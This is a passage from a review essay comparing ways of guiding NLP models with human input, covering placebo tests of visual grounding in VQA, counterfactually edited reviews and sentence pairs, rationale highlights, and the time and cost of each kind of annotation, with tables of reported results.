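The best-known placebo result comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested HINT and SCR, two methods that train a model to be more sensitive to the regions people consider relevant. The test set, VQA-CPv2, has different common answers from the training set. For yes/no questions, the more common answer is "no" in training and "yes" in the test.

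The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Regions marked | All questions: HINT | All questions: SCR | Yes/no: HINT | Yes/no: SCR | Other: HINT | Other: SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 67.2 | 73.4 | 47.1 | 46.4 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 66.9 | 74.7 | 46.9 | 45.1 |

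The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were small and not statistically significant. Choosing new random regions on every pass through the data worked just as well. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the regions and added a loss that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy.

Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where anything that weakens the tendency to answer "no" helps. All these methods also lowered accuracy on the training data. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, HINT and SCR with relevant regions lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

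Although the totals were equal, SCR scored 48.0% with relevant regions and 45.1% with random ones on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers. The content of the marks may have mattered there, even though the gain over no marks was less than a point.

### Evidence that the content can matter

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) replied with *VisFIS*, a method that does beat its placebo. It trains a model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, to give low-confidence answers from the unmarked regions alone, to keep its answer the same when the unmarked regions change, and to give explanations that match the marks. The table shows accuracy on questions whose mix of types differs from the mix in training. "Random hiding" trains on images with random parts removed and needs no marks.

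| Dataset and model | Labels only | Random hiding | VisFIS, random marks | VisFIS, real marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI, UpDn | 36.8 | 39.1 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| GQA, UpDn | 31.8 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 34.9 |
| VQA-HAT, UpDn | 28.8 | 29.3 | 27.5 | 31.2 |
| CLEVR-XAI, LXMERT | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

Random marks lowered accuracy in every row, probably because they train the model to be uncertain even when the evidence is visible. The loss therefore does not work equally well with all marks. The benefit is fairly measured by the lead over the best method without marks, which is 4.7 points in the first row and 1.1 in the last. The largest gain came from computer-generated images with exact marks. On VQA-HAT, the only one of these datasets whose marks came from tracking what people looked at, the lead was 1.9 points.

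Ying and colleagues also defend the link between explanations and accuracy. When an explanation accurately reflected what the model used, the model had about a 90% chance of answering correctly if the explanation agreed closely with the human marks, and about a 12.5% chance if agreement was poorest. When the explanation was not accurate in this way, agreement barely predicted whether the answer was correct. But across models, such measures predicted accuracy on the shifted questions no better than in-distribution accuracy did.

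Another reply is that earlier tests used bad marks. These models receive only a list of objects that a detector found in the picture. If the detector misses a cow, the method may mark some other object in the same place. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of their training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them. Matching by location alone marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, compared with 2.6 when the object's identity had to match too.

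They repaired the training data by adding the missing objects and correcting the wrong ones. On OOD questions, the gain from VisFIS rose from 0.9 points to 3.3, and HINT went from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.1. On test questions where the detector had found everything relevant, VisFIS gained 6.3 points after the repair. Marking objects by location alone gave a score 2.4 points lower, so accurate marks contributed to this gain.

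The repair helped about as much as the marks did. On those questions, it raised the score for training on labels alone by 6.6 points, from 55.9% to 62.5%, and VisFIS then added 6.3 points, bringing the score to 68.8%.

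## Comparisons at equal numbers of examples

Each counterfactual edit adds a training example, so researchers can separate the benefit of editing from the benefit of more data by comparing models trained on equal numbers of examples. For instance, they can train one model on 1,700 reviews and 1,700 edited copies, and another on 3,400 ordinary reviews.

### How people edited the texts

Kaushik and colleagues recruited editors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They accepted only US residents who had completed at least 500 jobs and had an approval rate above 97%. The final data contain edits by 518 people.

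For the film reviews, the researchers left out the longest fifth and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half of them favourable. They gave each review to two workers and asked them to edit it so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every edited review, rejected about 2%, and randomly chose one edit to keep for each original. This left 1,707 originals with their edits for training and 488 for testing.

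Workers reversed the reviews in many ways, such as replacing adjectives, changing the star rating, adding sarcastic quotation marks, or turning a fact into a hope, so that "is fantastic" became "is supposed to be fantastic". Two people editing the same review mostly changed different words. In the shortest reviews, both people changed about 42% of the positions that either one changed, compared with only 16% in the longest.

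The sentence pairs came from SNLI and had three possible labels. Workers rewrote the second sentence to fit each of the two other labels, then did the same with the first sentence, giving four edited pairs per original. Three other workers checked every label, and the researchers settled any disagreements. After dropping about 9% of the data, the researchers had 6,664 edited pairs for training, or about 8,300 with the originals.

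### Edited reviews against new reviews

In some of the study's comparisons, adding the edits to the 1,707 originals doubled the training set, so any improvement could have come from its size. But the researchers also trained each model on 3,400 ordinary reviews, and the table compares these models with ones trained on 3,400 reviews of which half were edits. The figures are accuracy in percent. The Bi-LSTM is an older kind of neural network without pretraining.

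| Test data | SVM, ordinary | SVM, half edits | Bi-LSTM, ordinary | Bi-LSTM, half edits | BERT, ordinary | BERT, half edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1 | 83.7 | 80.4 | 81.5 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 54.3 | 87.3 | 59.6 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon | 74.7 | 77.1 | 65.9 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter | 61.2 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp | 81.8 | 87.6 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

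Edits helped all three models on all three new sources. With two more models included, edits did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons of a model on a new source. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points on the new sources and lost 1.7 on the original one.

The largest gains were on edited reviews, but that test favours models trained on edits. Editing leaves traces, and BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. Machine-made edits can also improve accuracy more on edited tests than on ordinary ones. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), adding them raised accuracy from 62.8% to 74.6% on edited pairs, but only from 87.2% to 88.4% on the ordinary test. The edits also enlarged the training set.

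The unedited reviews in these comparisons came from the same website as the originals. Training the SVM on more of them did little to improve its performance on edited reviews, where it scored 60.9% after training on 19,000. Kaushik and colleagues did not report how models trained on those 19,000 reviews performed on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp. Those results would have shown how many new reviews it takes to match an edit.

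The first tests on new sources also had unequal numbers of favourable and unfavourable texts. In their follow-up study, Kaushik and colleagues balanced the labels and repeated the comparison with four models. Models trained on the edits did better in all 12 comparisons, and BERT gained 3.3 points on Amazon, 10.2 on Twitter and 2.3 on Yelp. But some of the most striking gains shrank. The Bi-LSTM had gained 16.8 points on Amazon in the first study, while a version with attention gained only 2.5 in the second.

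The follow-up also tested whether automatic rewrites worked as well as human edits. Four systems rewrote each review with the opposite sentiment. On Amazon, BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% with these rewrites, compared with 80.0% with ordinary reviews and 83.3% with human edits. On Twitter, rewrites from two of the systems beat ordinary reviews by more than six points, but no system's rewrites matched the human edits on any source.

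### Edited sentence pairs against new pairs

The first study compared BERT models trained on 8,300 sentence pairs that included edits with BERT models trained on 8,300 pairs that didn't. The edits raised accuracy from 44.6% to 64.6% on test pairs with edited first sentences, and from 66.1% to 69.6% on those with edited second sentences. They lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%.

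The edits also weakened the shortcut of guessing the label from the second sentence alone. A network given only that sentence scored 60.2% after training on ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on the set with edits. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.7%. The drop from 60.2% to 44.0% is to be expected, because editing the first sentence gives the same second sentence several different labels. But all these tests used SNLI pairs or edited versions of them.

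Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested the same edits on data from a new source. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 pairs that included edits, on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and on only the 1,700 original pairs that the editors had started from, known as seeds. They drew the ordinary set five times and trained 20 models with varied settings for each training set. They tested the models on the 20,000 validation pairs of MNLI, which come from ten kinds of writing.

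The edited set did better than the seeds alone but no better than the ordinary set of the same size. Comparing the edited set only with the seeds would have made editing look successful.

The three kinds of model were also tested on ten separate abilities, such as handling numbers, antonyms and spelling errors. On most of these tests, models trained on the edited set again did about as well as those trained on the ordinary one. The clear exception was a negation test, which adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair without changing the correct label. Models trained with edits did worse on it than models trained on ordinary pairs, or even on the seeds alone. HANS was too hard to show differences between the training sets, since every model scored below 3%.

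Huang and colleagues then counted the distinct word sequences in each training set.

| Length of sequence | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 pairs with edits | 1,700 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Two words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| Three words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| Four words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The edits added 21,000 four-word sequences to the seeds, or about 3.2 per edit. Expanding the seeds to match the ordinary set in size and variety would add about 5.8 sequences per new pair. By this rough measure, an edit adds just over half as much new wording as a new pair. Huang and colleagues suggest that the added wording may be why edits improved on the seeds. They did not vary the amount of added wording while holding the number of examples fixed, so the evidence is only correlational.

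### One kind of edit at a time

Edits can also vary in the kind of change people make. According to the linear account of incomplete edits, a model would learn to ignore causes that editors leave unchanged. To test this, Joshi and He used automatic rules to sort the sentence-pair edits into six kinds. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single kind, and compared it with a RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on edited pairs of each kind, averaged over five samples of the training data.

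| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Quantities | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.1 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| Word swaps | 81.8 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Insertions | 71.1 | 79.0 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 68.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.2 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

Training on insertions fits the prediction, since it raised accuracy on insertions by 7.6 points and lowered it on negation by 9. The other two kinds of edit helped everywhere, at least a little. In Joshi and He's main results, which use one sample of the data, training on word swaps also did worse than training on ordinary pairs on five of the six kinds, but that loss disappeared across the five samples. The harm therefore seems real for insertions, but it is doubtful for the other kinds. Every test here consists of edited pairs, which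 puts the ordinary training set at a disadvantage.

Mixing the edits into more ordinary data removed most of the harm. When 700 of the 7,000 pairs were edits, no model fell more than 1.5 points below the ordinary baseline on any kind of edit. The gain from training and testing on the same kind of edit also shrank, to between 0.9 and 3.6 points.

Joshi and He ran a similar test on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, replacing 683 of 9,427 training examples with edits. Training on word swaps raised accuracy on all five kinds of edit they tested, by 1.7 to 11.8 points. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on those edits by 10 points but lowered it by 2 or 3 points on word and phrase swaps.

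They next kept the training set at 1,400 sentence pairs and widened the mix of edits from insertions alone to all six kinds. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added kinds, and with all six, the edited set did better than ordinary pairs. This is better evidence for the value of variety than the count of word sequences is, because the number of examples stayed the same.

Adding more edits of the same mixed sort did not preserve that lead. On MNLI, the edited set gave better results than ordinary pairs only below about 2,000 examples and worse results above that, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' result at 8,300. On yes/no questions, adding more edits lowered the score on a second question set. Joshi and He suspect that workers keep making the same few kinds of change, so a larger set of edits covers few new causes.

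The edits even strengthened some shortcuts. Contradictions were already the majority of seed pairs with "no" or "not" in the second sentence, and their share was larger in the edited data, probably because adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence. On the negation test that Huang and colleagues had used, models trained with edits scored 49.6%, against 57.5% for models trained with ordinary pairs. They also scored lower, 55.7% against 63.3%, on natural MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but no contradiction, so the strange phrase added in the negation test does not explain the failure. Among pairs whose sentences share most of their words, the second sentence followed from the first in an even larger share after editing, which reinforces the shortcut that HANS targets.

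### Why reviews and sentence pairs differ

The choice of model is one possible reason the results differ. The review experiments used BERT and weaker models, whereas Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa, which had more pretraining. Joshi and He trained BERT and RoBERTa on sentence pairs and tested them on MNLI. With edits, BERT's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, while RoBERTa's fell from 73.8% to 70.0%, so a stronger model seems to need edits less.

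But RoBERTa still benefited from edited reviews. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, trained it on 8,173 sentences from film reviews. When about a quarter of these came from the human edits, accuracy rose by 2.4 points on tweets and 1.5 on Amazon, and fell by 0.2 on Yelp. BERT's gains were larger and included Yelp. Still, RoBERTa's two gains count against the idea that the sentence-pair experiment used too much data for edits to help, since this training set was about as large.

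Edited reviews and edited sentence pairs both repeat most of their original text, yet edited reviews still outperform new ones. Repetitive wording therefore doesn't explain the difference between the tasks either.

The proportion of edits may matter more. Edits made up half of the edited review set and four-fifths of the sentence-pair set. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) replaced growing shares of ordinary examples with edits and found that linear classifiers improved on new sources only up to a point, with an equal mix working best. Huang and colleagues did not try an equal mix at 8,300 pairs, so too many edits could explain part of their result. The proportion can't easily explain the results for yes/no questions, where Khashabi and colleagues used an equal mix and found no advantage at equal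 size.

I think the most convincing explanation is the difference in what the edits change. Sen and colleagues found that 98% of the review edits added or removed words that express approval or disapproval. The words workers inserted most often in reviews included "great", "best" and "bad", which mean much the same on Yelp. In sentence pairs they included "man", "sitting" and "playing", which don't indicate the label without the other sentence. Katakkar and colleagues' highlights differed between the two tasks in the same way.

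Edits to reviews are probably also more complete. To reverse a long review, an editor has to change nearly every passage that conveys the verdict. But an editor can contradict a sentence about two children eating by changing only "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have worked, but since the number stays the same, the edit doesn't show the model that numbers matter.

If this is right, edits should also help in other tasks where a fairly stable vocabulary signals the label. Sen and colleagues tested sentiment, sexism and hate speech. In each task, they replaced ordinary examples with edited ones so that the total stayed the same. The table gives BERT's F1 scores.

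| Task | Same source: ordinary | Same source: with edits | New source: ordinary | New source: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89 | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| Sexism | 84 | 81 | 56 | 66 |
| Hate speech | 98 | 93 | 63 | 66 |

Edits helped on the new source in all three tasks, but tasks where editors changed the typical vocabulary more often didn't always gain more. About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gender word and 98% of the sentiment edits changed an emotional word, yet the gain for sexism was five times as large. The ordinary model for sexism was also the weakest of the three, which left more room for improvement.

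### Looser edits

If small edits are too narrow, larger ones might keep the benefit and add variety. Howard and colleagues built a system that rewrites a sentence more freely. It picks out the main things the sentence mentions, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A GPT-2 language model trained only on sentences of the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence that must mention them. One version keeps the original's opening words as long as they sound neutral, and the other keeps only the first word.

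The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in percent, averaged over 30 runs. Every training set has 8,173 sentences. In every row but the first, 2,203 of them are edits.

| Edits in the training set | Film reviews | Contrast sets | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 86.9 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Human edits | 93.1 | 92.8 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |
| Automatic swaps of opposites | 92.7 | 89.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
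| Rewrites, neutral opening kept | 92.9 | 90.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Rewrites, first word kept | 92.6 | 88.2 | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 |

The rewrites did better than automatic word swaps on every new source. They matched human edits on Amazon and avoided the slight loss that human edits caused on Yelp, but achieved less than half of their gain on Twitter. When the system could choose among several rewrites, picking those closest to the original gave higher accuracy (77.7% on Twitter and 92.0% on Amazon) than picking the most distant ones (77.0% and 91.5%). Dropping the requirement that rewrites mention the same things as the original lowered accuracy on every new source. The rewrites also reached a plateau like the one Joshi and He had found, since increasing their number from 4,732 to 7,489 improved accuracy on contrast sets but not on Amazon.

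When the researchers checked 50 rewrites from each version by hand, only 46% and 40% had clearly reversed the sentiment in acceptable English. The comparison also isn't quite equal, because the rewrites drew on labels that the ordinary training set lacked. The GPT-2 models had learned sentiment from SST-2, another labelled set of film-review sentences, and some of the gain could come from that data.

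### False alarms from the right words

Edits can also make a model rely too heavily on a relevant feature. One of the sexism edits changes "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport", which removes the sexism by replacing only the word for women. In Sen and colleagues' linear classifier, training with such edits lowered the weight on "football", a spurious word, from 2.98 to 1.25. It also raised the weight on "women" from 3.67 to 6.08, though many harmless posts mention women.

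In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) measured the consequences on posts that mention gender or another identity. They used HateCheck, a set of short test cases written to expose errors in hate-speech classifiers, and real posts from new sources. The table shows BERT's error rates in percent. False alarms are harmless posts that it flagged, and misses are sexist or hateful posts that it did not flag.

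| Test | False alarms: ordinary | False alarms: with edits | Misses: ordinary | Misses: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | 16 | 37 | 64 | 33 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32 | 49 | 57 | 41 |
| Hate speech, real posts | 36 | 43 | 44 | 24 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24 | 8 | 35 | 13 |

Overall F1 rose in every row, but false alarms also rose in three of the four. On real posts, the sexism classifier wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless posts. These may include posts from people reporting abuse they have received. Misses also fell, so part of the change could come from flagging more often in general. The researchers did not adjust the models to flag equally often.

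In the exception, BERT trained with edits made fewer errors of both kinds. It correctly accepted sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the ordinary model had flagged as hate speech. Sen and colleagues point out that over half of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words, which may have taught the model to look beyond the name of the group.

That suggests varying the edits. The researchers trained models on data in which a fifth of the examples were edits. These edits changed gender and identity words, made other kinds of changes such as adding a negation, or were an equal mixture of the two. On HateCheck, BERT raised the most false alarms in both tasks when trained with edits to gender and identity words. For hate speech, the mixture reduced false alarms without lowering F1. The choice is harder for sexism, because edits to gender words raised F1 most on the new source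 in the 2021 study.

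## Comparisons at equal time or cost

Very few researchers have compared human-guided corrections with extra training data at equal time or cost and then tested the models on data from a new source. Joshi and colleagues compared highlights with labels this way, and Khashabi and colleagues compared altered questions with newly written ones. Other studies match only the number of labels, though some report working times that allow a rough estimate of how the methods compare at equal time.

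### Half an hour of highlights against a day of labels

Joshi and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled excerpts from film reviews and compared three ways to use extra annotation time. Workers could label new excerpts, highlight the evidence in excerpts that already had labels, or label and highlight new ones. To time each task, the researchers hired 178 Mechanical Turk workers to annotate the same 200 excerpts, with three workers per excerpt. On average, an excerpt took 141 seconds to label, 110 seconds to highlight, and 263 seconds to label and highlight.

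They used these averages to convert time into numbers of examples.

| Extra time | Excerpts labelled | Excerpts highlighted | Excerpts labelled and highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 13 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 hours | 128 | 163 | 68 |
| 24 hours | 615 | 783 | 328 |
| 48 hours | 1,229 | 1,556 | 657 |

They then trained BigBird, the 2020 network from their other experiments, three times on each dataset and tested it on Amazon, Yelp and long film reviews. On average, 30 minutes of highlighting did about as well as 24 hours of labelling, with or without highlights. Highlighting 16 old excerpts thus helped about as much as labelling 615 new ones. Labels began to help noticeably only at around 24 hours and helped more at 48, while the benefit of highlights grew slowly after the first half hour. They concluded that highlights suit small budgets and that labels, alone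 or with highlights, suit large ones.

Labels also gave better results on contrast sets at 48 hours. The table shows the percentage of sets that the model got entirely right, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Extra time | Labels | Highlights | Labels and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 ± 6.8 | 71.8 ± 6.8 | 71.8 ± 6.8 |
| 10 minutes | 68.2 ± 10.2 | 73.8 ± 2.4 | 65.0 ± 3.4 |
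| 30 minutes | 68.7 ± 9.2 | 72.2 ± 4.4 | 65.2 ± 16.9 |
| 5 hours | 71.6 ± 3.0 | 72.4 ± 4.6 | 74.5 ± 5.0 |
| 24 hours | 71.6 ± 8.8 | 73.4 ± 5.4 | 70.7 ± 11.9 |
| 48 hours | 77.1 ± 1.5 | 73.4 ± 5.4 | 78.7 ± 1.1 |

The first rows indicate how noisy these figures are. Ten minutes of labelling adds four excerpts to a training set of 1,000, which should make almost no difference, yet the score fell by 3.7 points. Differences of a few points between the other cells could easily be chance too.

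On contrast sets, 30 minutes of highlights gave 72.2%, 24 hours of labels gave 71.6% and no extra work gave 71.8%. Highlights and labels scored about the same because neither had a measurable effect. Both helped on the unseen review collections, but labels only started to have an effect at roughly 24 hours, so the 48-to-1 time ratio comes from a point that puts labels at a disadvantage.

On a third kind of test, which used artificial sentences to check single abilities, 13 labels gave a much lower error rate than any other number, including 1,229. Highlights also did best at 10 and 30 minutes and then generally got worse. There is no obvious reason why a model would learn more from 13 labels than from 1,229, so this again looks like noise.

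The early gain from highlights, if it is real, may not come from what people marked. Sixteen highlighted excerpts contain very little information about which words express sentiment. The highlight loss could have helped by making training more stable, as it sometimes did with random words in the placebo tests. This experiment had no random-word condition to test this.

### The missing second day

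A more basic problem with the 48-hour budget for highlights is that it allows for 1,556 excerpts, but only 1,000 were available to highlight. At 110 seconds each, workers would finish all 1,000 in about 31 hours.

The published contrast-set results for 24 and 48 hours of highlighting are identical to the second decimal place, including the standard deviations, and the accuracies on the development data are also identical. One set of results looks like a copy of the other, since 24 hours covers 783 excerpts and 48 hours covers all 1,000. The experiment therefore gives no reliable evidence about highlighting after the first 24 hours. Still, a team that only highlights old examples eventually runs out of them, while a team that labels new ones can continue as long as it has unlabelled text.

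Joshi and colleagues suggest that labels were slow to help because their workers judged excerpts differently from the people who labelled the original data, so a few new labels would introduce an inconsistency that only a large number would outweigh. If so, the experiment partly measures the effect of changing annotators. This explanation is doubtful because, according to their description of the method, the workers annotated only the 200 excerpts used for timing. The researchers drew the examples for each budget from the existing training set, so the added excerpts presumably kept their original labels.

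### How long a label takes

The comparison also depends on the figure of 141 seconds per label, which seems slow for deciding whether a short excerpt is favourable. The researchers apparently expected workers to be faster. They paid $0.25 per label and state that every worker earned at least $16 an hour, which would require an average of at most 56 seconds per label. At 141 seconds, workers would earn $6.40 an hour. The discrepancy may arise because the recorded times include pauses, such as when a worker leaves the page open.

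Other projects paid much less for a judgement. *CEBaB* (2022), a collection of restaurant reviews, paid $0.35 for rating a batch of ten, or 3.5 cents each. That would pay for ten seconds of work at $12.60 an hour. *WANLI* (2022), a collection of sentence pairs, paid workers $0.12 per pair, and they earned a median of $22.72 an hour. This implies about 19 seconds per pair, even though workers could also revise the sentences.

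The table recalculates the time needed for 615 labels and for 16 highlights, the amounts that gave similar accuracy on the unseen reviews.

| Seconds per label | Seconds per highlighted excerpt | Time for 615 labels | Time for 16 highlights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 | 110 | 24 hours | 30 minutes | 48 |
| 19 | 110 | 3.2 hours | 30 minutes | 6.5 |
| 10 | 110 | 1.7 hours | 30 minutes | 3.4 |
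| 10 | 30 | 1.7 hours | 8 minutes | 13 |

If a label takes ten seconds, the advantage of highlights falls from a factor of 48 to 3.4. The last row covers the possibility that the highlighting times also include pauses. If labeling and highlighting both take only a fraction of the measured time, much of the original ratio remains. Nine computer science students produced similar trends in a smaller trial on the same excerpts, which is some reason to trust the relative times.

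Highlights come out ahead in every row because there were only 16 of them, compared with 615 labels. The more serious doubt is whether the two had the same effect, and three noisy runs aren't enough to tell.

### A hundred reviews against 1,707

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, used highlights to generate more training data. Annotators highlighted phrases of up to three words in film reviews. A language model then replaced 5% of the unhighlighted words in copies of each review, and the copies kept the original label. If "dreadful" is highlighted and "Spielberg" isn't, some copies may contain another director's name, which weakens the link between Spielberg and the label.

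In a second stage, annotators corrected two kinds of mistake in the trained model, using a program that listed the phrases that most influenced its predictions. When the model relied on an irrelevant phrase, the system made copies with that phrase replaced. When the model overlooked a relevant phrase, the system added the sentence containing it as a new training example.

The table shows the percent accuracy of RoBERTa, a 2019 model, averaged over ten runs. The edited reviews are those from Kaushik and colleagues.

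| Training data | Film reviews (same source) | Twitter | Film-review sentences | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 labelled reviews | 88.6 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 89.6 |
| 50 plus 50 more labels, chosen by uncertainty | 88.6 | 78.6 | 80.5 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| 50 plus 350 copies, any words replaced | 89.7 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| 50 highlighted, plus 350 copies | 90.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
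| 100 highlighted and corrected, plus 700 copies | 90.8 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| 1,707 labelled reviews | 93.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
| 1,707 labelled reviews and 1,707 human edits | 92.7 | 70.0 | 80.3 | 91.9 | 90.5 |

The model did better with 100 highlighted and corrected reviews than with the full set of 1,707 labels on three of the four new sources. The largest lead was 9.1 points on Twitter, but 50 labels with no highlights also beat the full set there, by 6.1 points. More film reviews seem to have made the model worse on tweets, so a team could get most of that lead by using less data, without highlights or corrections. On the other three sources, the corrected model averaged 88.7%, compared with 88.1% for the full set and 86.8% for 50 labels.

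The third row is a control, since replacing any words at random requires no highlights. Random replacement raised the average over the four new sources by 0.5 points, while copies that preserved the highlighted words raised it by 1.8. The difference of about 1.3 points is a rough estimate of what the annotators' choice of words added, because results on Twitter varied by as much as nine points between runs.

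Lu and colleagues describe their method as almost 28 times as efficient as human editing. Annotators took 184 seconds to highlight a review, so 100 reviews took 5.1 hours, while 1,707 edits at five minutes each would take 142 hours. The calculation leaves out the second stage, in which people check the phrases the model relies on. It also leaves out quality control, in which the researchers inspected the highlights by hand and sent back about 9% of the reviews. Every model, including those with "50 labels", also had 245 labelled validation reviews for deciding when to stop training.

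The comparison with plain labels is closer. Going from 100 labelled reviews to 1,707 takes another 1,607 labels. Highlighting 100 reviews is quicker than adding those labels if each label takes more than 11 seconds. If checking the model's phrases takes as long as highlighting did, the threshold rises to 23 seconds. Reading a 160-word review takes about 40 seconds at an ordinary pace, so highlighting probably saves time here.

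That still isn't the best use of the same hours for extra training data. At 40 seconds per label, 5.1 hours would be enough for about 460 more labels, but the researchers did not test a model with 560. In their closest comparison, both sides have 100 labelled reviews. Highlights and corrections add between 0.7 and 1.9 points on each new source, but they also take at least five more hours of work.

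The instructions barred annotators from highlighting numerical ratings, because other review sites use different scales. This may also have helped, since it gave the model information about the new sources that ordinary labels don't contain.

### What each job costs

The table lists the times and prices researchers reported for labels, highlights and edits. The 19 seconds for a sentence pair is calculated from the pay, and the $0.60 for a new question is an assumption.

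| Job | Project | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a film-review excerpt | Joshi and colleagues | 141 seconds | $0.25 |
| Rate a restaurant review | *CEBaB* | – | $0.035 |
| Label a sentence pair and revise it if useful | *WANLI* | 19 seconds | $0.12 |
| Highlight a labelled excerpt | Joshi and colleagues | 110 seconds | $0.30 |
| Label and highlight an excerpt | Joshi and colleagues | 263 seconds | $0.35 |
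| Highlight a full film review | Lu and colleagues | 184 seconds | – |
| Edit a full film review | Kaushik and colleagues | 5 minutes | $0.65 |
| Edit a sentence in a pair | Kaushik and colleagues | 4 minutes | $0.65 |
| Check an edited pair | Kaushik and colleagues | – | $0.15 |
| Edit one aspect of a restaurant review | *CEBaB* | – | $0.25 |
| Alter a yes/no question | Khashabi and colleagues | – | $0.20 |
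| Write a new question | Khashabi and colleagues | – | $0.60 |

Prices vary too much between projects to combine freely because pay rates and text lengths differ. Comparisons within a project are safer. For restaurant reviews, an edit cost about seven times as much as a rating.

A usable edit can also cost more than a single edit. Kaushik and colleagues paid for two edits of each film review and kept one, so each usable edit cost $1.30. The three checks on each edited sentence pair added $0.45. The whole study cost $10,778.14. Lu and colleagues cite more than $10,000 as the cost of revising 2,500 film reviews, but that total also covers the sentence pairs.

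The 1,707 edited reviews in the training set cost about $2,200, at $1.30 each. If labelling a full review costs 10 cents, the same money would pay for 22,000 labels. The edited reviews beat an equal number of new reviews, but it is unknown whether they would have done so at equal cost.

The cost of expert edits is harder to estimate. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets themselves, because it is difficult to explain to crowd workers exactly what the dataset should test. They estimate that this takes a small fraction of the effort needed to build a new dataset. That estimate is plausible for a test set of a few hundred examples, but a training set needs many more, and experts' time costs more than crowd workers'.

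### When an altered question is worth its price

Khashabi and colleagues varied the assumed cost of an edited question relative to a new one, using yes/no questions from BoolQ. Workers changed, added or removed up to four words in a question to reverse its answer, and other workers checked the results. This produced a collection of about 17,000 questions from about 4,000 originals.

Let r be the price of an altered question divided by the price of a new one. A group of one new question and its three altered versions then costs 1 + 3r times as much as a new question alone. A budget that pays for 1,500 new questions could instead pay for the following numbers of complete groups.

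| Cost ratio r | Groups of four | Total questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1/3 | 750 | 3,000 |

When r is 1, the budget buys as many altered questions as new ones. On two of the three tests, training on 3,700 separate questions worked no better or worse than training on 3,700 questions in groups of up to four. An altered question therefore helped about as much as a new one on those tests, so altered questions could have an advantage at equal cost only if the budget bought more of them.

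The advantage appeared at a ratio of about 0.6 and grew as alterations became cheaper. At 0.6, Khashabi and colleagues report a 9% gain on questions altered by experts and a 4.5% gain on questions from MultiRC, a different dataset, although the relevant graph's caption gives 3 to 5%. At a ratio of one third, they estimate the gains at about 10% and 5%.

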